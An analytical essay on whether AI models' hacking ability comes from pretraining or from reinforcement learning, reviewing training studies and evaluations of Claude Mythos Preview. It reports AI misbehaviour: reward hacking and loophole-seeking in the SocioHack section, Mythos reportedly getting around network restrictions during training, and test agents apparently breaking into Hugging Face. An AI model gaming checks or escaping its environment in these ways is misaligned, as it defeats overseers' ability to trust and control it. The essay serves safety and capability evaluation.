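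Training that only draws out a model's existing abilities could still make it much better at hacking, because small gains at each step multiply over a long attack. If training raises the chance of getting each of 50 steps right from 80% to 95%, the model learns no new step, but its chance of completing the attack without retries rises from about 1 in 70,000 to about 1 in 13. Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that a model answers in one go, and they suggest repeated interaction with an environment as one way reinforcement learning might still produce new abilities.

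### Building tasks that a program can check

Training on success requires a large supply of tasks with reliable checks. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026), David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, describes how his team builds these tasks. Each one starts with a vulnerable program packaged to behave identically on every run. The agent gets tools for working on the program and must submit an input that makes it misbehave. A grading program then runs the input and observes the result. Brumley advises against using a language model as the judge, because models readily generate claims of successful hacks without demonstrating them.

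Real programs often contain several flaws, which complicates training. If the grader rewards any crash, the agent can keep finding the easiest flaw and never learn to look for the others, but if the task description points to a particular flaw, the agent doesn't have to search. Careful preparation doesn't avoid the problem. Brumley says that half of the hand-made programs in a hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, contained vulnerabilities that the organisers didn't know about.

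His solution is to ask the agent to audit the whole program without saying whether it has any flaws or how many. The grader credits each distinct flaw once, including flaws the task's designers didn't know about, and penalises submissions that trigger nothing. This is closer to what a security tester does, but grading is harder because the grader must determine whether two different crashes have the same cause.

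Brumley also grades how far an agent gets in exploiting a flaw. His team's test based on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, has 16 levels, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. He proposes choosing what a model practises next based on the level where it gets stuck. If a model takes full control in 0.01% of attempts but triggers the flaw in 5%, rewarding it for triggering the flaw would give a learning signal on 56% of problems, compared with 0.16% if only full control were rewarded.

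Brumley says his team has supplied some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. This indicates that AI companies can train on large numbers of hacking tasks and need not depend on the few hundred challenges in public collections. But Brumley is describing his own team's product, and his account doesn't establish how much the environments improved anyone's models.

### What published training studies found

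Published studies use smaller models and far fewer tasks, but they report results before and after training. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old capture-the-flag challenges into working environments. Two language models attempted them, sometimes with hints from people's published solutions. The researchers kept 486 attempts that had retrieved the flag, at most two per challenge, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on them.

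*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, used no working environments. One language model played a contestant, and another played the computer, making up its responses with the help of a human contestant's write-up. Published write-ups usually leave out failed attempts, so this method added plausible ones. For training, the researchers kept the 9,464 conversations that ended with the correct flag and passed several other checks.

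Normann and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 successful attempts by another model, then trained it on its own attempts. They rewarded it for gaining full control, with a bonus for doing so efficiently.

| Study | Training | Test | Before | After |
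| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo, 32 billion parameters | 486 successful attempts by other models | 323 capture-the-flag tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero, 32 billion parameters | 9,464 simulated attempts | The same 323 tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Normann and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, first stage | 2,000 successful attempts by another model | 12 scenarios, 20 rounds of action | 40.8% | 79.2% |
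| Normann and colleagues, second stage | Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | The same 12 scenarios | 79.2% | 93.3% |

The first three rows used ordinary next-token prediction on text selected for success. CTF-Dojo's best model scored slightly higher than the two models that supplied its examples (24.5% and 30.3% on the same tests), because selecting the successes had removed much of those models' bad work. But the gains were largest on the easiest tasks. About half of the 32 additional tasks it solved came from a set meant for high-school students, and it still solved only 10.4% of university-level challenges.

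Cyber-Zero's result suggests that models can learn hacking without real feedback, since the computer's responses in its training text were invented. But Cyber-Zero used nearly 20 times as many examples as CTF-Dojo, so the comparison doesn't show that invented responses are as good as real ones. Both papers trained models on other models' attempts, and the CTF-Dojo paper names reinforcement learning as a natural next step.

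Only the last row isolates what a model gained from practising on its own attempts after learning from examples. Normann and colleagues kept the test's passwords, file locations and other details out of training. Over ten runs of each scenario, the finished model failed eight times in 120, always on the one family of weaknesses they had withheld from training. It succeeded in the other two runs on that family, so the training carried over only slightly to an unfamiliar kind of weakness. Opus 4.7, a far larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, solved every scenario within 20 rounds, but the small model did better when both were limited to five, at 78.3% against 66.7%.

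Muzsai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but how much it helped is uncertain. In their introduction, they report that the share of challenges solved within eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. In their results section, they report gains of 80 percentage points for two of three versions, which implies a much lower starting point. The number of challenges solved at least once was slightly lower for the version trained without hints, but the number it solved in most of its attempts was higher.

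Training a model on defensive security tasks can improve its other skills too. *CVE-Factory* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on up to 4,000 recorded attempts at repairing known vulnerabilities. The trained model also improved at general command-line work, especially on harder tasks.

All the starting models in these studies had been through general post-training, so none of the studies measures what a model with only pretraining could do. They do show that a modest amount of training on success produces large gains on the kind of task the model practised.

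In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) call for defenders to move from agents that follow workflows designed by people to agents trained to discover vulnerabilities. They argue that safeguards in commercial products won't stop attackers, who can train openly available models themselves, and that an attacker with thousands of targets can profit from a low success rate. They want defenders to confine the trained agents to monitored practice networks and pass on what they find to purely defensive systems. The paper doesn't test whether trained agents work better, although the studies above give some reason to expect that they would. Companies have since moved in this direction. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on security tasks.

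### Training against prompting on the same budget

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with searching using the same number of attempts, which the security studies don't do. Its experiment tests how well models find loopholes in laws and regulations, using SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations, such as rules on drug patents and airline tickets, with later amendments removed. The model reads the rules and proposes a plan, and a simulator scores how successful the plan would be. Nobody asks the model to look for loopholes. Each time it finds one, a new rule closes it.

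Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with three ways of using the same model without changing its parameters. The table gives the share of real or planted loopholes that each method found:

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | The invented ones, moved to fictional worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Repeated prompting, with each new rule added to the prompt | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
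| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Evolving the prompts by combining and varying them | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Reinforcement learning found far more loopholes in real regulations than repeated prompting did. In a simulation of social media, its best score was 25 times as high, but that is only one of 72 environments. Both methods started from the same model, could generate the same number of plans, and received the same kind of feedback about closed loopholes, so reinforcement learning's advantage most likely comes from updating the parameters. The comparison doesn't control for the extra computation that those updates require.

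Reinforcement learning had no clear lead on the other two sets, and independent sampling did best in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues explain that these environments centre on planted loopholes, so progress stops soon after a method finds them. The real regulations have more loopholes left after the obvious ones are closed. This fits the findings of Yue and colleagues reasonably well, because wide sampling is enough when the answers are already within the model's usual range. The result is only suggestive for hacking, because a language model judged whether each plan worked, without running it on a real computer, and a language model also matched each plan to a loophole.

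### When the check is not the goal

SocioHack also shows that a model can succeed by the measure used in training without doing what people want. Its plans complied with the rules but defeated their purpose. When the scoring system's penalties were raised to 20 times their usual size, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. In longer runs, some later plans used the same trick, reworded to comply with the new rules.

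Outcome-based reinforcement learning therefore replaces one mismatch with another. Pretraining optimises likeness to text, while reinforcement learning optimises the average result of a check:

J_check = E[R_check]

Reward hacking happens when a model raises J_check without doing the intended task. For example, under the rewards that Muzsai and colleagues used, a model could get 0.8 per challenge by running correctly formatted, error-free code that had nothing to do with the flag.

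A shortcut can crowd out the intended skill if it is easier to find. Suppose an agent retrieves a flag in the intended way in 1% of its attempts, and in another 5% it finds a copy that the designers left in the wrong place. If it learns to imitate all its successes perfectly, its score will rise from 6% to 100%, but it will solve the task as intended in only about 17% of attempts, up from 1%, because five out of six of the successes it imitates used the shortcut. Training then stops improving it, since every attempt earns the full reward.

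*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises this concern about CTF-Dojo, where an attempt qualified as training text if the agent retrieved the flag by any means. The CTF-Dojo researchers read a fifth of the attempts, but they were looking for traces of the hints. OpenAI's test agents apparently took a far more serious shortcut when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Reward hacking doesn't by itself show that a model is trying to get reward. The reward is a number that determines which attempts training makes more likely, and the model may never process it. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code has learned a way to pass tests, whereas an agent that aimed at reward would go further and, for example, alter the scoring program even if this meant leaving the task undone. Most known cases of reward hacking in language models are of the first kind.

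An agent that aims to complete tasks and one that aims to get reward can behave identically during training, because passing the test earns the reward. To tell them apart, a tester would have to offer the agent a choice between completing a task for no reward and collecting the reward without completing it. A model's written reasoning might not settle the matter, since a remark about getting a high reward could just mean doing well. This second aim, getting reward, is more plausible in a pretrained model than in a system that learned only by trial and error. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems that seek reward, so a model can already have the idea when reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen it.

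## What measured hacking ability shows

The published training studies used small models, and AI companies disclose little about how much security training their largest models have had. Outsiders can still measure how well the finished models hack. The most closely studied case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered its hacking ability too dangerous for a general release, so it set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access only to selected companies and software developers so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

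### Attacks on whole networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

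A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model from another point in its training. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this version also completed the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one with hacking ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a stronger one that Glasswing partners received.

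| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. If both versions had a 45% chance per attempt of finishing The Last Ones, their totals would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

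The first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The improvement looks steady in average steps completed, but like a new ability in the number of finished attacks. A small difference in reliability at each step can produce this jump. Under the earlier formula for tasks with many steps, if all 32 steps were equally hard and the model couldn't retry, it would finish 30% of its attempts with a 96.3% chance of getting each step right, and 60% with a 98.4% chance.

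Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expects a larger budget would bring better results. Heelan's experiment with exploits was limited by its budget in the same way.

The ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has been given access. AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The first version's failure on Cooling Tower is also hard to interpret, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial ones.

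### Turning weaknesses into working exploits

Mythos Preview's clearest advantage over earlier models is in writing exploits. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report its results on ExploitBench, the 16-level V8 test that Brumley described. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build an exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they choose within the program.

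Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities. No other model reached it with the same agent software. The only other success on the public scoreboard, on two vulnerabilities, used a company's private software. The figure of 21 counts vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview exploited at least once in six trials, three on each of two versions of the test, so its success rate in a single trial was lower. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's authors verified the results from the transcripts.

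*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two further comparisons from Anthropic's testing. One used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. The other used about a thousand open-source projects, which the models could attack through roughly 7,000 entry points.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
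| ExploitBench, 41 vulnerabilities: arbitrary code execution | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 vulnerabilities: exploited the assigned one | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym: obtained the secret by any route | 36 | 226 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source projects: full control of the program | 0 | 10 |

*Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, gives success rates of 72.4% for Mythos Preview and under 1% for Opus 4.6, apparently for the Firefox test. The higher rate would be 181 successes in 250 attempts.

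Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks, or 17% of the set, but some of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's authors told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow arbitrary code execution. If 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those it could have exploited. It had two hours for each task, and the standard protections were off. GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%, which suggests that Mythos Preview's score didn't reflect a lasting limit, although a longer time limit or different agent software can also raise a score.

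### Whether the models remembered the answers

A model might do well on old vulnerabilities because its training text described them. Two kinds of test reduce this worry. In one, Cheng and colleagues chose 12 attacks on blockchain programs, all first reported after the tested models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to reproduce all 12 in simulation within eight tries each. Its simulated thefts totaled $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's.

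In the other kind of test, the model looks for flaws that nobody has reported. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when users directed it to. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found this flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model didn't always manage to exploit the flaws it found. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart but couldn't produce a working exploit.

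Outsiders can't yet check most of these claims. When Anthropic published them, software developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and the company withheld the details of the rest so that attackers couldn't use them. It published hashes of some of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that those reports already existed. Anthropic also hired security professionals to review 198 reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

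These results are relevant to whether the best work in the training text limits what a model can do. In one ExploitBench task, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Seunghyun Lee, who built the test with Brumley, said that he had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and that they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique. This is one case, and a skilled human had already thought of the idea, but the model can't simply have copied a published solution.

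### How unusual the improvement was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, and a good part of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few difficult tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The difference didn't show on older tests because the best models were already close to the maximum score.

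The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. The best models have nearly completed every public test of this skill that Epoch AI knows of, so it looked at how many vulnerabilities were being found. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them, even with an older model.

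Earlier models could already find many flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. thezvi objects that such tests are fair only if the prompts don't hint at the answer, and challenges doubters to find new flaws of similar severity on a similar budget. He also notes that Opus 4.6 could exploit a showcased flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none.

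The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got much less from Mythos Preview. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly scanned it before. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks this suggests that AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It may also mean that few flaws remained for any tool to find, in which case we can't tell from curl which tool is better.

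Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Some of this comes from its skill with exploits, which lets it confirm suspected flaws.

Discovery therefore improved before exploitation did, although Hamin and Scott had judged in 2024 that AI systems couldn't yet help with discovery. We would expect this order if models learn to recognise flaws gradually from text but need practice to exploit them, which would support the weak conclusion that prediction is an inefficient way to learn hacking. However, exploitation also takes more steps, and models succeed at long tasks later even when they improve at every step at the same pace. We can't tell from the order which explanation is right.

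In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made this judgement against its own threshold. The rating is important for deciding who may use the model, but it isn't a success rate and can't be compared directly with the test results above.

### Where long attempts still break down

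Most of these tests measure only whether an attempt succeeded or how far it got. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recorded what happened within each attempt. It tested GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Qwen-3.6-plus, on 55 capture-the-flag challenges and on reproducing ten vulnerabilities in real software.

The paper calls these "base LLMs", meaning models without specialised agent software, not pretrained-only models. All four are finished products with post-training, so the results don't measure what next-token prediction achieves by itself.

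Zhang and colleagues analysed 157 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, and only one reached the flag:

| Furthest point that the target's responses confirmed | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Set-up failed before any useful contact with the target | 2 |
| Connected to the target | 8 |
| Sent input, with no confirmed effect | 114 |
| Received output that looked useful but remained unverified | 32 |
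| Retrieved the flag | 1 |

The models were better at planning than at carrying out a plan. When the researchers graded Sonnet 5's work on the 55 challenges, 17 of its strategies passed but none of its implementations did. The models also rarely recovered from failure. Of 447 revisions, 7.6% advanced the attempt, 85.0% made no difference and 7.2% set it back. In a small separate experiment, the researchers gave the models a structured diagnosis of what had gone wrong. With it, the models identified the original mistake in eight of nine cases, up from four, but wrote an exact fix in only three. On the real software, no attempt fully reproduced the intended flaw.

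Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can name a sensible strategy but not repair a broken one, and that this may be partly because published accounts of hacking lack failed attempts. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they observed only the models' behaviour. If it is right, they expect that training models on records of people or agents recovering from failure should mainly improve repair.

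The conditions were very different from AISI's, which may explain why the results look hard to reconcile. Attempts that were revised had three revisions on average, whereas AISI allowed 100 million tokens. The agent software was deliberately minimal, and Zhang and colleagues cite a model whose score on security tasks rose from 68.7% to 84.0% when only the agent software changed. They also didn't test Mythos Preview. The study is best read as a description of how capable models fail when they have little help and few chances to correct themselves, rather than as an upper limit on what they can do.

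### What "did not explicitly train" leaves open

None of these scores shows where the ability came from. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

Some accounts have turned this into a stronger claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for example, states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement but doesn't follow from it. A company that included some capture-the-flag challenges in a large mixture of programming tasks might still say it hadn't explicitly trained the model to write browser exploits. Sceptical readers think Anthropic meant only that it did no more security training than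 usual. They compare the statement to OpenAI's descriptions of a model with impressive mathematical results as a general model, which don't imply that the model had no reinforcement learning on mathematics.

A rival hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, using outcome-based reinforcement learning. The AI researcher who proposed it called it highly speculative and had no inside information. He argued that hacking suits this kind of training because there is plenty of software to practise on and success is easy to check. He added that Anthropic already had agent software and practice environments for programming. It had also been building hacking tests to check its models for danger, and could have turned these into training tasks fairly easily.

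His other reason is that more pretraining usually brings broad, modest gains, while a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training on that skill. Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at programming and less at most other things. If he is right, companies with smaller models could catch up by building similar training tasks. He expected openly available models to reach similar ability within about a year.

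The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a broad improvement can also produce a sharp rise in success at long tasks. Suppose a Firefox exploit takes 50 equally hard steps. A model that completes the exploit 1% of the time gets each step right 91.2% of the time. If a later model is no better on its first try but notices every failed step and retries it once, its success rate rises to 99.2% per step and about 68% for the whole exploit, close to the 72.4% that thezvi reports for Mythos Preview. Noticing a failure and trying again is useful in almost any programming task, so the model could have learned it without any security training. Anthropic's system card for the model, its main safety document, also describes a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, so the improvement doesn't seem limited to hacking.

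### Learning to hack by cheating in training

Critics also suggest that the model learned some of its hacking through reward hacking. They quote the system card, in which Anthropic says that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it shortcut its task. This happened in about 0.01% of episodes. One outsider estimated from public figures that the training included hundreds of millions of attempts. At that rate, even 100 million attempts would include 10,000 successful cheats. If the checks accepted the results, reinforcement learning would have made the actions behind them more likely, unintentionally training the model to hack.

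There are good reasons to doubt that this explains much. The practice environments probably resembled one another, so the model may have reused a few simple tricks, which would teach it little about browsers or operating systems. Rewarding a trick can also make a model more inclined to use it without making it more skilled. If the cheats had been well rewarded and easy to repeat, training would probably have made them far more common than one episode in 10,000, unless Anthropic kept fixing the flaws that allowed them. Figures for each period of training would help, since an average over the whole run could hide a sharp rise or fall.

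The critic who made the estimate was about 70% confident in the overall account. He was more confident that "did not explicitly train" is misleading if the model was repeatedly rewarded for breaking restrictions. Others replied that good programmers have most of the skills hacking requires, so a model that programs very well will also hack well, and its hacking ability needs no special explanation.

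### Transfer between tasks

That reply agrees with Anthropic's account, which credits gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. But companies now improve all three partly through reinforcement learning, so the agreement isn't proof that next-token prediction places no limit on hacking. In a typical reinforcement learning task for programming, the model edits a program, runs the tests and is rewarded if they pass. This teaches it to navigate a large codebase, guess why something fails and act on the result, all of which it also needs to do when searching for vulnerabilities.

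If this is where the ability came from, it is an example of transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. Each possible source of the ability has a different implication for the numbered argument:

| Main source of the hacking ability | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Next-token prediction taught the skill, and later training mostly made the model use it |
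| Reinforcement learning on code and other general tasks | Training on success was needed, but success at hacking wasn't |
| Reinforcement learning on security tasks | The model became good at hacking because its training rewarded hacking |
| Reward hacking during training | Training rewarded hacking by accident |

Only the first row would refute the claim that next-token prediction alone can't produce a very good hacker. The second row counts against premise 3, that training improves only what its loss rewards, because training on one kind of success would have improved another. It wouldn't show whether a model with only pretraining could do the same. In every row, pretraining could have supplied the knowledge of software that the later training built on.

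The rows can also overlap. Programming tasks often involve fixing a memory error or checking how a program handles bad input, which are also security tasks. A developer could in good faith leave out everything labelled "cybersecurity" and still give a model plenty of relevant practice.

### The comparison that would decide it

To separate these explanations, a developer would have to take one pretrained model and give copies of it different post-training:

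| Copy | Post-training | What its score would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only enough examples to make it use the tools and follow the task | What pretraining had taught |
| 2 | The same, then reinforcement learning on code and other tasks, with security tasks removed | The addition from transfer |
| 3 | The same as copy 2, with security tasks in place of some of the others | The addition from direct practice |

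Copies 2 and 3 would need the same total amount of reinforcement learning, or copy 3 might do better only because it trained for longer. The developer would also have to watch copy 2 for attempts to break out of its practice environments, because any that succeeded would give it practice at hacking. All three copies should use the same agent software and budget, and try to exploit vulnerabilities discovered after the training text was collected. The developer would have to make sure that none of them refused the tasks.

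A single success rate for each copy wouldn't be enough, because it could understate what pretraining contributed. Suppose the first copy solved each problem 2% of the time and the second 40%. With 100 independent attempts at each problem, the first copy would solve about 87% of the problems, which would suggest that it already had most of the ability and that reinforcement learning made it more reliable. If the first copy still solved almost nothing after thousands of attempts, that would be much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning created the skill.

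The test set would also have to be fairly large. A tester needs about 90 independent tasks for each copy to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one with conventional statistical reliability, so AISI's ten attempts at one range would be too few.

No company appears to have published this experiment. The nearest evidence from Anthropic comes from its later models, Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5, which Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. It came close to Mythos 5, the successor of Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them.

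Epoch AI gives comparable scores for some of these models on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks that the security company Irregular developed. The scores are the share of runs that a model fully completed:

| Model | Score on CyScenarioBench |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 0% |

If Anthropic's description is accurate, Opus 4.8 completed about one attack in six without deliberate security training. This is the best public evidence that hacking ability can come from pretraining or transfer from other tasks. The gap between Opus and Mythos is harder to explain. Direct practice would account for it, particularly if exploiting vulnerabilities depends more on practice than finding them does. Anthropic also said it avoided cyber tasks when training the Opus models, which suggests it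 might otherwise have included some. But Mythos is a different and probably much larger model (thezvi puts its price at roughly five times that of Opus), so better pretraining may explain the gap instead.

When Anthropic released an earlier model, Opus 4.7, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it said that during training it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability, meaning to lower it without lowering the model's other abilities. This shows that the company thought such a reduction was possible, at least to some degree. A comparison with an otherwise identical model that hadn't had this treatment would show how much the treatment lowered hacking ability and how much it lowered other abilities.

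OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber come closer to the ideal in one respect, because OpenAI built Cyber on Sol, but comparing them doesn't separate added skill from added willingness. The published studies of security training started from models with general post-training, so they resemble the comparison between copies 2 and 3, but on a far smaller scale and without controlling for the total amount of training. None of them includes copy 1, which would show what next-token prediction achieves with almost nothing added.
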